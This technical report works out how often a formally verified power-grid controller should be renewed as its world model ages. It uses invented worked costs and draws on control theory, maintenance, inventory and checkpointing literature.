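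How fast a model goes out of date also depends on its type. Holzinger and Colletti trained image classifiers on American school portraits up to various years and tested them on later ones. Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, started at about 93% accuracy and averaged 79% on later years. A small network without this structure fell only from 69% to about 62%. The most accurate models also lost accuracy fastest on product reviews, but on scientific abstracts all the main types lost it at about the same rate. On the portraits, the convolutional networks lost twice as many points as the small network but were still far more accurate on average over the later years, and they lost their lead only at the longest gaps between training and testing. An operator who renews often can therefore use an accurate model even if it goes out of date quickly.

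Training methods also have a large effect. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, a model trained on a single year of data lost 11.5% of its performance in two years, while a model trained with a method designed to last lost 2.64%.

There is little good evidence that ageing can be estimated from the data alone, by measuring how much recent data differ from the training data. Vela and colleagues saw models stay accurate while their data drifted considerably. Spoek and colleagues found no consistent relation between the yearly benefit of retraining and either the distance between the years' data or the number of detected changes. Because ageing rates vary so much by model and subject, an operator needs an ageing curve for its own controller.

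### Rare conditions that the average hides

A grid may come close to a violation in only a few hours a year, such as sunny spring afternoons with low demand. Suppose there are 20 such hours and the model's error is normally 3%. If the error triples to 9% in those hours and is unchanged otherwise, the average for the year rises only from 3.00% to 3.01%, so the ageing curve would look flat.

Solar power produces errors of this kind. *Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) compares two forecasts of household demand in Houston, using partly simulated solar output. The model without information about solar power made large errors around noon and when output changed quickly, but at night it was about as accurate as the model with it. A world model that omits recently installed panels would probably make large errors at the same times.

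Other large errors have nothing to do with the model's age. In tests by Hertel and colleagues, Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, did badly around holidays. For example, it predicted too much demand on 24 December, when many people in Germany take the day off although it is not an official holiday. Such an error returns every year, and a renewal that only refits the parameters may not fix it.

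The operator should therefore draw separate ageing curves for the dangerous conditions and look at the worst errors as well as the median. Vela and colleagues found cases where the median error stayed low while the gap between good and bad predictions widened. They also plotted the probability that a model's error was still less than twice its starting value. For a certificate, it would be more useful to plot the share of past world models whose assumptions still held at each age. If a model allowed for at most 150,000 unregistered solar roofs, the engineers would check when the real number passed that limit. Dalrymple wanted operators to compare incoming data with the claims used in a safety proof while the controller is running, and engineers can run the same checks on old data.

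Rare conditions also leave little evidence. If a model's assumptions held in all 20 dangerous hours of a year, their true failure rate in such hours could still be as high as 14%, because assumptions that fail that often would hold in all of 20 independent hours about 5% of the time. Hours from the same afternoon aren't independent, so they provide even weaker evidence. Deliberate tests and simulations of dangerous conditions can add evidence. The safety check on the interval covers how such model errors affect the probability of a violation.

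### When the controller changes the grid

Suppose the new controller charges its batteries at 2 a.m., when power is cheap. Its purchases push up the 2 a.m. price, so owners of electric cars set their chargers to 4 a.m. A trading company then adjusts its software to the new pattern. The world model still describes how the car owners and the trading software behaved before, so the controller has made its own model out of date. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, which means that using a model changes what it is supposed to predict.

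Data from before the deployment contain none of these responses. An ageing curve based on them measures how quickly the grid changed under the previous controller, and will usually understate the rate under the new one. Regol and colleagues' formulation has the same limitation, because its data change the same way whichever model is in use. The curve can also overstate the rate, for instance if steadier prices lead to steadier demand, but an operator shouldn't count on that before deployment.

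After deployment, the operator can freeze the world model again and test it on the data that arrive while the new controller is running. If the model goes out of date faster than the earlier curve predicted, people's responses to the new controller may be the reason. Comparing the results with those from a similar region that still uses the old controller would help rule out other causes, such as a change in fuel prices, though the comparison is imperfect if the two regions trade power.

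Renewing the controller more often may not help much with this kind of ageing. If the next controller moves its charging to 4 a.m., the car owners may move theirs again, and the same may happen after every renewal. Part of the loss then depends on how much each new controller's behaviour differs from the previous one's, rather than on the age of the data. It may be better to change the behaviour in small steps, or to include the owners' likely reaction to prices in the world model.

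### Widening the model with age

The ranges in a world model can allow for some ageing in advance. Suppose that the grid has between 120,000 and 140,000 unregistered solar roofs when the engineers collect the data, and that installers can add at most 150 a day. After s days, the upper limit is

140,000 + 150·s

When the data are 100 days old, the upper limit is 155,000. If people rarely remove panels, the lower limit can stay at 120,000. A certificate that expires at that age then has to cover every number from 120,000 to 155,000.

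The range need not grow linearly with the model's age. If a quantity moves up and down at random, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time, so a model four times as old needs a margin only twice as wide. Abrupt changes are harder to handle. A line can fail on the first day as easily as on the hundredth, so a range that has to include the failure must include it from the start. The model's age affects only the probability that the failure has already happened.

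Engineers can use past changes to decide how wide the margin should be. Ten years of records contain 36 separate periods of 100 days. If the engineers set the margin to the largest change in any of these periods, the chance that the next period exceeds it is at most 1 in 37, or 2.7%. This assumes that the next period resembles the earlier ones, which a new solar subsidy could easily make false.

A chance of 2.7% may be acceptable for an estimate of fuel costs, but it is far too high for a proof that must hold with near certainty. Reducing it to one in a million by this method would take about 270,000 years of data. The width therefore needs a justification beyond past records, such as the number of qualified installers or a rule that nobody may connect panels without a permit. Auditors of the world model should ask for that justification and check at each renewal that it still holds.

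A range for the number of solar roofs, however wide, does not cover a new type of inverter that responds differently to a drop in frequency. The engineers can add a general allowance for unknown disturbances, but it protects the grid only if it is large enough. They include the drawbacks of this extra caution when they calculate the renewal interval.

### The rate in the grid example

The £200 rate describes gradual ageing, with each day adding the same amount to the daily loss. Abrupt changes can give the same rate on average. Suppose they arrive at random, once every 50 days on average, and each adds £10,000 a day in losses until the next renewal. By age s, the operator expects s/50 changes, so the expected loss is

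(s/50) × £10,000 = £200 × s a day

The two grids have the same expected loss at every age, but their actual losses can differ widely. At 50 days, gradual ageing on the first grid costs £10,000 a day. On the second grid, where changes are abrupt, there is a 37% chance of no change, a 37% chance of one, and a 26% chance of two or more, which would cost at least £20,000 a day. A signal that detects the changes is therefore worth much more on the second grid, where many scheduled renewals would replace a model that is still as good as new.

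The rate is also hard to estimate when abrupt changes cause most of the loss. An operator that has seen seven changes in 350 days would estimate one every 50 days, which gives a = £200. But with only seven changes, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about one change in 125 days to one in 24. That puts a between £80 and £410, even if the operator knows the cost of each change exactly.

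## Measure what is lost when one controller replaces another

A new controller performs better than the old one because its world model is more up to date, but switching to it costs money. In the grid example, this switchover loss is £20,000 per renewal. Adding £20,000 for computing and £50,000 for review brings the renewal cost, K, to £90,000. The table breaks the switchover loss down by source, again with invented figures.

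| Source of loss | What happens on the grid | Loss per renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Transients | The frequency swings after the change, and the operator pays generators to correct it | £1,000 |
| Lost internal state | The new controller lacks the old one's running estimates and gives poor commands until it has rebuilt them | £2,000 |
| Time under the backup policy | The backup runs for three hours and keeps extra generators going, at £2,000 an hour | £6,000 |
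| Staff relearning | Control-room staff don't yet know how the new controller behaves and override good commands | £7,000 |
| Poor decisions near the end of a term | The old controller leaves the batteries too empty | £4,000 |

An operator can learn a lot about transients and internal state from control theory, and research on battery scheduling helps with decisions near the end of a term. The operator will need its own records to measure time spent under the backup policy and staff relearning.

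### Why switching too often can cause instability

Switching between two stable controllers can make a disturbance grow, even though each controller alone would bring the system back to normal. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2025) gives an example with two state variables, so we can plot the state as a point on a plane, with normal operation at the centre. Under controller A the point spirals inwards along a shrinking ellipse, and under controller B along a shrinking circle. Suppose the point starts on the short axis of the ellipse, at a distance of 1 from the centre.

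1. Controller A runs for a quarter of a turn. The point is now on the long axis, at a distance of about 1.27.
2. Controller B runs for three quarters of a turn. This brings the point back to the short axis, but only reduces the distance to about 1.10.

Each cycle therefore makes the disturbance about 10% larger. Either controller would have removed it if left alone.

The remedy is to wait longer between switches. Engineers can measure the disturbance with a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that falls while a controller is running. Each controller has its own function, so the measured value may jump at a switch, by a factor of at most μ. It then decays at a rate d. If the next switch comes after a time τ, the value has changed by a factor of at most

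μ · e^(−dτ)

This is less than 1 if τ is greater than ln(μ)/d.

Hespanha and Morse (1999) proved in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that the gaps between switches need to be long enough only on average. Their condition allows at most N₀ + t/τ switches in any period of length t, where N₀ leaves room for a few switches in quick succession. They showed that a sufficient τ exists for any finite set of stable linear systems and for nonlinear systems that have suitable Lyapunov functions. The explicit formula ln(μ)/d follows from the same assumptions, and Della Rossa and Tanwani give it in different notation.

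Suppose that μ = 4 and d = 0.5 per hour on the grid. Then the average gap must exceed

ln(4)/0.5 ≈ 2.8 hours

With a gap of four hours, the disturbance shrinks to at most 54% of its previous size each time. With a gap of two hours, the upper bound is 1.47 times its previous size, so the formula no longer rules out growth. The disturbance may still shrink, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

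If a controller acts in discrete steps and the measure falls by a fraction ρ in each step, the average gap must exceed −ln(μ)/ln(1 − ρ) steps (*Distributed Leader-Follower Consensus for Uncertain Multiagent Systems with Time-Triggered Switching*, 2025). With μ = 4 and a fall of 1% in each one-minute step, the minimum is about 138 minutes.

A week is about 60 times as long as 2.8 hours, so this limit will rarely affect the renewal interval. Disturbances on a grid die away much faster than a world model goes out of date.

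The limit matters more for the backup policy, because a monitor that hands control to the backup at every alarm and returns it a few minutes later could switch dozens of times a day. It is better to let the backup take over at once and delay the return than to make every controller stay in charge for a minimum time, since Hespanha and Morse warn that a nonlinear system may run away during that time. If the main controller might run for only minutes before the next alarm, the backup should keep control for at least 5.6 hours, which is twice the minimum gap, because each cycle includes two switches.

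The values of μ and d must also hold for every pair of controllers, and each renewal introduces a new controller. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) derives a similar limit for systems with unknown dynamics, and its minimum gap depends on the outgoing and incoming controllers. An operator could likewise recalculate the limit at each renewal.

### Joining two certificates

Even a stable switch can be unsafe if it happens in the wrong state. Dalrymple's certificates start from a condition on the state, so the new one guarantees nothing if that condition is false when the new controller takes over. Let E be the set of states in which the old controller may end, and S the set of states from which the new certificate guarantees safety. The two certificates fit together if

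E ⊆ S

Every state in E must also be in S. If the old certificate allows a probability p₁ of a violation or of ending outside E, and the new one allows a probability p₂ of a violation, the probability of a violation over both terms is at most p₁ + p₂, plus the risk from the switchover.

Suppose the old controller ends its term with a frequency between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz and the batteries between 40% and 80% full. The new certificate covers starting frequencies from 49.85 to 50.15 Hz and charges from 50% to 90%. It therefore covers every frequency the old controller might leave, but not charges between 40% and 50%. If the batteries are 45% full at the switchover, nobody has proved that the new controller is safe.

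The engineers could try to extend the new proof down to 40%, or let the backup policy charge the batteries to 50% first, if it has a certificate that covers this. They could also have given the old controller a **terminal constraint**, a condition that the state must meet at the end of the term, in this case a charge of at least 50%. But the old controller is already in service when the engineers verify its successor, so it's too late to add the constraint. It makes more sense to agree on a fixed handover set from the beginning and require every controller to be safe from any state in the set and to end its term inside it.

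A small handover set makes the new proof easier because it has fewer starting states to cover. However, the old controller must then steer the grid into a narrow range of states before the controller expires, which may be expensive. Allowing a range of charge levels is usually better than requiring one exact level.

A changed world model can also undermine the fit, because the engineers calculated E in the old, now outdated model and the grid may end up outside E. The operator should measure the grid's state just before the switchover and go ahead only if it is in S. If the new model includes a type of battery that the old one left out, the old certificate doesn't cover that battery's charge, so the operator can check it only by measuring.

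### Bumpless transfer

A controller's memory is part of the state as well. Many controllers add up past frequency errors, so a lasting power shortage gradually increases the command. Suppose the old controller's command to the batteries has risen to 300 MW. If the new controller starts with an empty memory and commands 220 MW, the supply suddenly drops by 80 MW though nothing else on the grid has changed. **Bumpless transfer** means switching controllers without such a jump.

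*H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes a method that runs two controllers in parallel. At the switch, the new controller starts from the internal state that makes its recent inputs and outputs match the real ones as closely as possible. *A decentralized scalable approach to voltage control of DC islanded microgrids* (2015) describes a method for small direct-current grids in which the new controller follows the old one's command signal. The operator must wait until the two signals are similar before switching, which may take some time.

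Controllers can also output changes to the command instead of the command itself. A shared component adds up the changes, so a new controller continues from the current command. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) tested this method by switching between manual control and two types of automatic controller. The transitions were smooth, even when the system was still responding to an earlier change.

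The benefit of bumpless transfer can be large when switches are frequent. In a simulated circuit in *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems* (2024), it smoothed the controller's output, which under ordinary switching had many abrupt changes of the kind that can damage components. But none of these results includes the financial cost of a jump, so a grid operator can't use them to estimate how much of the £3,000 for transients and lost internal state bumpless transfer would save.

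Another difficulty is that bumpless methods usually require a precise model of the whole system, according to *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024), although some use past data to set the new controller's internal state. Past data seem the better choice for a neural network with memory. Engineers could feed it the last few hours of measurements before it takes control.

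A network without memory can also cause a jump, because it has learned to give a different command in the same situation. Engineers could smooth the change by blending the two controllers' commands for an hour, but neither certificate covers the blend. If one controller steers a robot to the left of an obstacle and the other steers it to the right, the average of their commands leads straight into it. The engineers should either verify the blend separately or build a limit on sudden command changes into the new controller before they verify it.

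### Decisions near the end of a term

The old controller's incentive to drain the batteries before it expires also costs money. On its last evening, it might sell 200 MWh at £20 per MWh and earn £4,000. If the next controller has to buy the same amount back at £80 per MWh, it pays £16,000, so the operator loses £12,000. A terminal constraint of at least 50% charge would keep the grid safe, but the old controller would still sell everything above 50%.

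One correction is a **terminal value**, which credits the controller for the charge it leaves behind. With a terminal value of £70 per MWh, the controller would no longer sell for £20. The value needs to be roughly right, because if it is far too high, the controller will buy expensive power just to leave the batteries full.

The other correction is to let the planning horizons overlap, so that the old controller plans for several days beyond its expiry, when another controller will be in charge. This is easy in model predictive control, in which a controller plans over a long horizon, carries out only the first decisions and then plans again. The certificate can still end on its original date, because it need not cover the whole planning horizon.

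*How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the length of the horizon affects profit. The study scheduled four storage systems over three months of Danish electricity prices, making a new plan each day. The fast systems take 9 to 12 hours to charge or discharge fully, and the slow ones 45 to 56 hours. The table shows how much profit each method lost compared with a horizon that was always long enough.

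| Storage system | One-day plan that must end at its starting charge | Two-day horizon | Five-day horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Fast, inefficient | 41% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Slow | 36% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Slow, with leakage | 127% | 49% | 0.2% |

A two-day horizon was almost perfect for the fast, efficient system but cost the leaking one about half its profit. The losses in the one-day column show how much an exact terminal constraint can reduce profit, though a grid controller would face that constraint once per term instead of every day.

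Engineers can check whether a horizon is long enough by planning twice, once with the lowest final charge the batteries can reach and once with the highest. If both plans have the same charge at the end of the first day, nothing that happens after the horizon can change what the controller should do on that day. Prat and colleagues proved this for a broad class of storage problems. On some days, the shortest sufficient horizon was as long as 410 hours, or 17 days. It also depends on the order of the prices. When they rearranged the later prices for one day, the shortest sufficient horizon varied from 36 to 91 hours.

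Sometimes no horizon is long enough. Suppose a battery returns 81% of the energy put into it, and the price is £100 today and will stay between £81 and £100 from tomorrow. Selling now to buy back later loses money because of the wasted energy, and waiting to sell later loses money because the price is lower. The best action today therefore depends on how much charge the battery must have at the end, however far away the end is. The operator then needs a terminal value.

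The test assumes that the forecast prices are correct and that the batteries are too small to affect them. The grid controller's batteries may well be large enough to affect prices, so the operator should treat the test as a guide. For batteries like those in the table, planning five days past expiry looks like a sensible starting point.

### Immediate, staged and parallel switchovers

| Method | What the operator does | Main advantage | Main drawback |
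|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Gives the new controller the whole grid at once | The change is short, and only one controller acts at a time | A fault affects the whole grid |
| Staged | Gives it one region, then the others | The operator can stop after seeing a fault in one region | Old and new controllers act on the same grid, which needs its own proof |
| Parallel | Runs it without sending its commands, then switches | Many software faults show up before they can do harm | The trial can't show how the grid responds to the new commands |

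A staged switchover gives the new controller a few regions of the grid first, much as software companies often start by releasing a new version to a small share of their users. Faults are usually harder to contain on a grid than in an app, because connected regions share the same frequency. If the old and new controllers both respond to a drop in frequency, they may together add too much power. A staged switchover is therefore more attractive for regions that can run separately.

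The measured evidence from control theory concerns how smoothly controllers can be switched. In the wind-turbine method, the old and new controllers run in parallel to provide data for setting the new one's internal state. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* describes a staged switchover. A complex new controller takes over first, causing a moderate disturbance. Once this has died away, a simpler version replaces it with hardly any further disturbance. Neither result shows how often a parallel or staged switchover would prevent a serious fault on a grid.

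A long parallel run has a hidden cost because it lengthens the lead time. If the run lasts a week, the new controller's data will be seven days older throughout its term. If each day of age costs £200 a day, the operator loses an extra £1,400 a day, or £42,000 over a 30-day term, which is more than twice the whole switchover loss. A one-day run costs £6,000 over the same term, or nothing extra if it fits into the time reviewers need anyway.

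For the grid, a short parallel run followed by an immediate switchover at a quiet hour is probably the best choice. The operator should switch a few hours before the old certificate expires, so it can go back to the old controller if something goes wrong. Going back counts as another switch towards the dwell-time limit, and the grid must be in a state that the old certificate covers.

### Estimating the loss and the risk

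Engineers can estimate the loss from a switchover by simulating the same days with a perfect handover and subtracting the simulated cost from the actual cost. In the simulation, the old controller has no expiry date to plan for, the new one starts with the right internal state, and neither the backup nor needless overrides interrupt it. Because simulations are imperfect, the engineers should make the same comparison for ordinary weeks and subtract any difference from the estimate. Comparing costs before and after the switchover doesn't isolate the loss, because the new controller also benefits from a fresher model and the weather may have changed.

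Losses will vary from one switchover to the next. If they have a standard deviation of £15,000, the average of nine switchovers has a standard error of £5,000. An estimate of £20,000 would then have a 95% range of roughly £10,000 to £30,000. Rehearsals in a simulator can provide a first estimate before the operator has any records.

The switchover risk, q, is the probability that a renewal itself causes a safety violation, for instance because engineers load the wrong version of the software or connect a sensor to the wrong input. In the grid example, q = 0.00004, or one in 25,000. Because this risk recurs at every renewal, it also affects the shortest safe interval.

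No operator could measure such a small probability by waiting for failures. After n switchovers without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 0.00004 would take 75,000 switchovers, or more than 1,400 years of weekly renewals.

It is more practical to split the risk into parts. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in one switchover in 250, and the backup policy fails to contain one such fault in 100. Then

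q = 0.004 × 0.01 = 0.00004

By the same rule, 750 rehearsals without a dangerous fault would support the first factor, and 300 deliberately introduced faults, all contained by the backup, would support the second. The total is 1,050 tests instead of 75,000, though their results are only as reliable as the test system.

The second factor must describe how the backup performs after a faulty switchover, not in normal operation, because a wrongly connected sensor could give both the new controller and the backup wrong readings. If the backup failed after one fault in ten, q would be 0.0004, ten times the figure in the example. The introduced faults should therefore include some that affect both controllers, and the backup should use separate sensors where possible.

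## Calculate the interval with the lowest total cost

The operator now has estimates of the two numbers that matter most for cost. Each renewal costs K = £90,000, and each day of the model's age adds a = £200 to the daily loss. Spread over a term of T days, the renewal cost comes to K/T a day, so longer terms make it smaller. If the data are new when the controller enters service, the loss from staleness rises from zero to aT on the last day and averages aT/2. The average daily cost is therefore

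C(T) = K/T + aT/2

A little algebra turns this into

C(T) = (√(K/T) − √(aT/2))² + √(2Ka)

A square is never negative, so the cost is lowest when the bracket is zero. This happens when K/T equals aT/2, which gives

T* = √(2K/a)

For the grid, T* = √(180,000/200) = √900 = 30 days. Renewals then cost £3,000 a day and staleness another £3,000, or £6,000 in total. Renewing every week, the period Kolly and Segerie gave as an example, would cost about £13,600 a day, almost all of it for renewals.

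Only losses that grow with the controller's age affect T*. If a fresh controller already loses £5,000 a day because the world model is crude, the operator pays that daily amount whatever the interval.

The formula is old and well supported by evidence from other fields, but nobody appears to have tested it on a verified controller.

### How precise the estimates need to be

| Interval in days | Renewals, per day | Staleness, per day | Total per day | Above the minimum |
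|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £9,000 | £1,000 | £10,000 | 67% |
| 15 | £6,000 | £1,500 | £7,500 | 25% |
| 20 | £4,500 | £2,000 | £6,500 | 8% |
| 30 | £3,000 | £3,000 | £6,000 | 0% |
| 45 | £2,000 | £4,500 | £6,500 | 8% |
| 60 | £1,500 | £6,000 | £7,500 | 25% |
| 90 | £1,000 | £9,000 | £10,000 | 67% |

The cost curve is flat near its lowest point. An interval that is twice or half the best one costs 25% more, because

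C(T)/C(T*) = ½(T/T* + T*/T)

The square root further reduces the effect of estimation errors. An operator who overestimates K by a factor of four will choose an interval only twice as long as the best one, which raises the total cost by 25%. A fourfold error in a has the same effect on cost. Errors in both can cancel out or compound. If the estimate of K is four times too high and the estimate of a is four times too low, the interval will be four times too long and the total cost will more than double.

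An operator with little data can still choose a reasonable interval. With only seven abrupt changes in 350 days, a could be anywhere from £80 to £410, so the best interval could be anywhere from 21 to 47 days. But choosing 30 days would cost at most about 11% more than the best interval. Uncertainty about the switchover loss matters even less, because the best interval only varies from 28 to 32 days if that loss is between £10,000 and £30,000.

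The operator can also round the interval to a convenient number. A 28-day interval costs only £14 a day more than a 30-day one, and it puts every switchover on the same day of the week.

Setting the interval too short costs more than setting it too long by the same number of days. Renewing 20 days early adds £4,000 a day, while renewing 20 days late adds £800 a day. On cost alone, an operator who is unsure should therefore choose the longer interval, though safety limits may require the shorter one.

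### When loss does not grow in a straight line

If the daily loss at age s is a·sᵖ, the average over a term is aTᵖ/(p + 1), and the best interval becomes

T* = [K(p + 1)/(ap)]^(1/(p+1))

With p = 1, this is the square-root formula. Ageing accelerates if p is above 1 and slows down if p is below 1. The units of the parameter a depend on p, so for each p, the table below uses the value of a that gives a loss of £6,000 per day at 30 days.

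| p | Best interval | Lowest daily cost | Extra cost at half the best interval | Extra cost at twice the best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 days | £6,870 | 14% | 11% |
| 1 | 30 days | £6,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 27 days | £4,950 | 42% | 67% |

The penalty for missing the best interval changes a lot, even though the interval itself changes little. With p = 2, doubling the best interval gives a higher total cost than halving it, but renewing 20 days late still gives a lower total cost than renewing 20 days early.

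At the best interval, the operator spends p times as much on renewals as it loses through staleness. Setting the two costs equal therefore gives the best interval only if p = 1. With p = 2, it would give 34 days instead of 27.

An equivalent formula has long existed for machines whose failure rate rises as a power of their age. Nakagawa (1981), in *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure*, collects it with several variants, and some of them fit controllers well. In one, a machine has a constant failure rate for a fixed time and only then begins to wear out. A world model with generous ranges may behave like this. If staleness costs nothing for the first s₀ days and then grows by a each day, the best interval is

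T* = √(2K/a + s₀²)

With s₀ = 40 days, this gives an interval of 50 days. The operator should replace the controller only ten days after the losses begin, because the first 40 days have already spread the renewal cost over a long period.

Another variant covers maintenance that sometimes achieves nothing, which Nakagawa attributes to wrong adjustments, bad parts and damage during the work. A renewal might likewise leave the world model no better than before, perhaps because of faulty measurements. If a share f of renewals fails at random, the average loss from staleness rises by a factor of (1 + f)/(1 − f). If one renewal in ten fails, the best interval falls from 30 to 27 days, and the daily cost rises to about £6,630. On these assumptions, an operator should renew slightly more often when renewals are unreliable.

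### Lead time and caution from the first day

So far the data have been new at the start of each term. In practice they are already L days old, and the daily cost is

C(T) = K/T + aL + aT/2

A ten-day lead time costs the grid operator an extra £2,000 a day, but the best interval is still 30 days because this extra cost, aL, is the same for every T. If loss accelerates, lead time shortens the best interval, because the term then covers a steeper part of the loss curve. With p = 2, a ten-day lead time reduces the best interval from 27 to 23 days.

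Nakagawa models the same problem as the replacement of a machine with a used one of age x, where newer machines cost more. The operator can use the result to decide how much to pay for a shorter lead time. Each day saved is worth aT per renewal, which is £6,000 for a 30-day term, the same amount that a one-day parallel run costs over that term. Overtime that brings the review forward by a day is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than £6,000.

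The certificate can cause a more serious complication. Its ranges have to cover the conditions at the end of the term. If the controller guards against those conditions from the start, it pays for the extra caution every day, and its loss is aT throughout the term instead of rising to aT at the end. The cost is then

C(T) = K/T + aT

and the best interval is √(K/a), or about 21 days, at a daily cost of £8,490.

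Most controllers will probably fall between these cases, since some of the loss comes from outdated forecasts and some from caution. An operator who doesn't know the proportions could choose 25 days, which costs less than 2% more than the best interval in either case. Engineers may also be able to reduce the caution by giving the controller the model's age as an input and proving the controller safe for ranges that widen day by day. It could then operate less cautiously early in the term, although the proof would be harder.

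### What cheaper verification would change

| What becomes cheaper | K | Best interval | Lowest daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £90,000 | 30 days | £6,000 |
| Computing is free | £70,000 | 26 days | £5,290 |
| Review is free | £40,000 | 20 days | £4,000 |
| Both are free | £20,000 | 14 days | £2,830 |
| Both are free and the switchover loss halves | £10,000 | 10 days | £2,000 |

Even if AI tools eliminated the cost of computing and review, the £20,000 switchover loss would still make it uneconomic to renew much more often than every two weeks. A 78% cut in the renewal cost, K, shortens the interval by only 53%. It also reduces the lowest total daily cost, √(2Ka), by 53%, because both are proportional to the square root of K.

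Free computing alone makes little difference. The grid operator would gain much more from better software for reviewers than from faster proof search, assuming proof search succeeds at all.

### The same formula in factories and computer centres

The engineer Ford Whitman Harris published the square-root formula in 1913, in the magazine *Factory*, to calculate how many parts to make at once. Workers must set up the machines for every batch, so larger batches mean fewer setups but more parts in storage. *Ford Whitman Harris's Economical Lot Size Model* (Erlenkotter, 2013) traces the formula's history and mentions a possible inspiration, Lord Kelvin's 1881 rule for the thickness of electrical cables. A thicker cable costs more but wastes less energy, and the best thickness also depends on a square root.

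Practical Ecommerce's *Save Money on Inventory with EOQ* gives the version that shops use today:

order size = √(2 × cost per order × demand / carrying cost per unit)

Dividing the order size by daily demand gives the time between orders. The cost per order then corresponds to *K*, and the daily carrying cost of one unit multiplied by daily demand corresponds to *a*. Stock falls steadily between deliveries and a controller's loss rises steadily between renewals, so both average half their highest value.

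By 1929, other writers had produced about 38 derivations of formulas for the same problem. When one professor presented his simplified version, several people in the audience suggested a simpler one, which was Harris's. Erlenkotter also notes that later methods for reducing set-up costs led to smaller batches. Cheaper verification would similarly lead to shorter terms.

Computer operators face the same choice when they save the state of a long calculation. After a failure, the computer resumes from the last saved state, or checkpoint, so saving more often reduces the work it must repeat but takes more time. If each save takes time δ and the average time between failures is M, the best interval is √(2δM). Young derived this rule in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) because the operators he knew of relied on rules of thumb with little justification. At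 one IBM installation, a save took 15 seconds and the average time between failures was 14.72 hours, so the best interval was 21 minutes.

A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so the expected loss per hour is T/(2M). In the grid, δ corresponds to K and 1/M corresponds to a.

Young's rule is still in use after fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). El-Sayed and Schroeder tested it in *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice* by replaying nearly a decade of failure logs, which covered 23,600 failures on 20 systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory. For each system, they searched for the fixed interval that would have wasted the least time. Young's rule was usually within 2% of it, even though failures on many systems did not follow the random pattern that Young assumed. An error of a factor of two in M increased the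 wasted time by roughly 5–10%, compared with the 6% that the cost formula predicts.

Young's rule becomes inaccurate when each save takes a large share of the time between failures. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) derives a correction and checks it against simulations. With five-minute saves and one failure a day, the corrected interval is 117 minutes, compared with 120 under Young's rule. With a failure every 15 minutes, the corrected interval is 9 minutes, compared with 12. A grid operator can ignore the correction because three hours under the backup policy is 0.4% of a 30-day term.

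Large computer centres also combine several kinds of checkpoint, some quick and some slow. *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) shows that the lowest overhead is then roughly a sum of square roots, one for each kind. An operator could similarly refit the model's parameters often and revise its structure less often. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) makes the same distinction for forecasting models and cites evidence that revising a model's structure less often can save a lot of computing without reducing accuracy.

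For example, suppose refitting the parameters costs £40,000 in total and removes nine tenths of the staleness, while a structural revision costs another £50,000 and removes the rest. Refitting every three weeks and revising the structure at every third renewal would cost about £5,220 a day, 13% less than a full renewal every 30 days.

For verified controllers, as for factories and computers, we assume that each renewal has a fixed cost, that the loss grows in proportion to time, and that the cycle repeats indefinitely. But while a checkpoint restores a calculation exactly, a new controller starts with outdated data and may introduce new faults.

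### When a schedule does not pay

Some results from machine maintenance theory seem to contradict the checkpoint rule. In age replacement, the operator replaces a part when it fails or reaches a certain age, whichever comes first. Fox (1965) explains in *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy* that this makes sense if a failure costs more than a planned replacement and the failure rate strictly increases with age. If the failure rate is constant, an old part that still works is as good as a new one, so the best replacement age is infinite, as *A Revisit of Age-Based Replacement Models With Exponential Failure Distributions* (2022) shows.

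Barlow and Hunter (1960), in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, compared two maintenance policies. One of them is closer to controller renewal. The operator replaces the machine on fixed dates and, between those dates, repairs each failure just enough to keep it running. In Nakagawa's notation, the average cost is

C(T) = (c₁ ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt + c₂)/T

where c₁ is the cost of a repair, c₂ the cost of a replacement and r(t) the failure rate at age t. If r(t) rises in proportion to age, this is the grid formula with different letters. If r(t) is constant, the repairs cost the same per day at every T, and the cost falls for as long as the operator puts off the replacement.

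Yet computer failures in Young's model and the abrupt grid changes in the earlier example also arrive at a constant rate. A fixed interval is still worthwhile in both cases because the losses build up. The longer a calculation has run since the last checkpoint, the more work a failure destroys. A power line missing from the world model costs £10,000 every day until the next renewal. A repaired machine, by contrast, costs nothing more until it fails again.

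The operator should therefore check whether losses accumulate between renewals, which can happen even if the changes that cause them never become more frequent. If a warning signal let the operator correct each change immediately for a fixed price, little would accumulate and there would be little cost reason to renew on a schedule. There would be no cost reason if the ageing curve were flat, because T* becomes infinite when a is zero. The certificate might still need an expiry date for safety.

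### When the formula fails

A model's errors can cost nothing for a time. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of an estate agency whose price model is out of date for studio flats while its customers ask only about mansions. Similarly, a grid model that omits many new solar panels matters less in December, when the panels generate little power. If a is £350 in the summer half of the year and £50 in the winter half, the best intervals are about 23 and 60 days. Using each interval in its own half of the year would cost an average of £5,470 a day, 9% less than renewing every 30 days all year.

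Timing matters more if the change happens on a particular date. If new electricity tariffs take effect every 1 April, a model built on March data is out of date almost as soon as it enters service. Moving that one renewal is better than shortening every term. *When to Retrain* (2026) describes an experiment in which the patterns in the data switched every 1,000 steps, and a fixed retraining schedule matched the switches only by luck.

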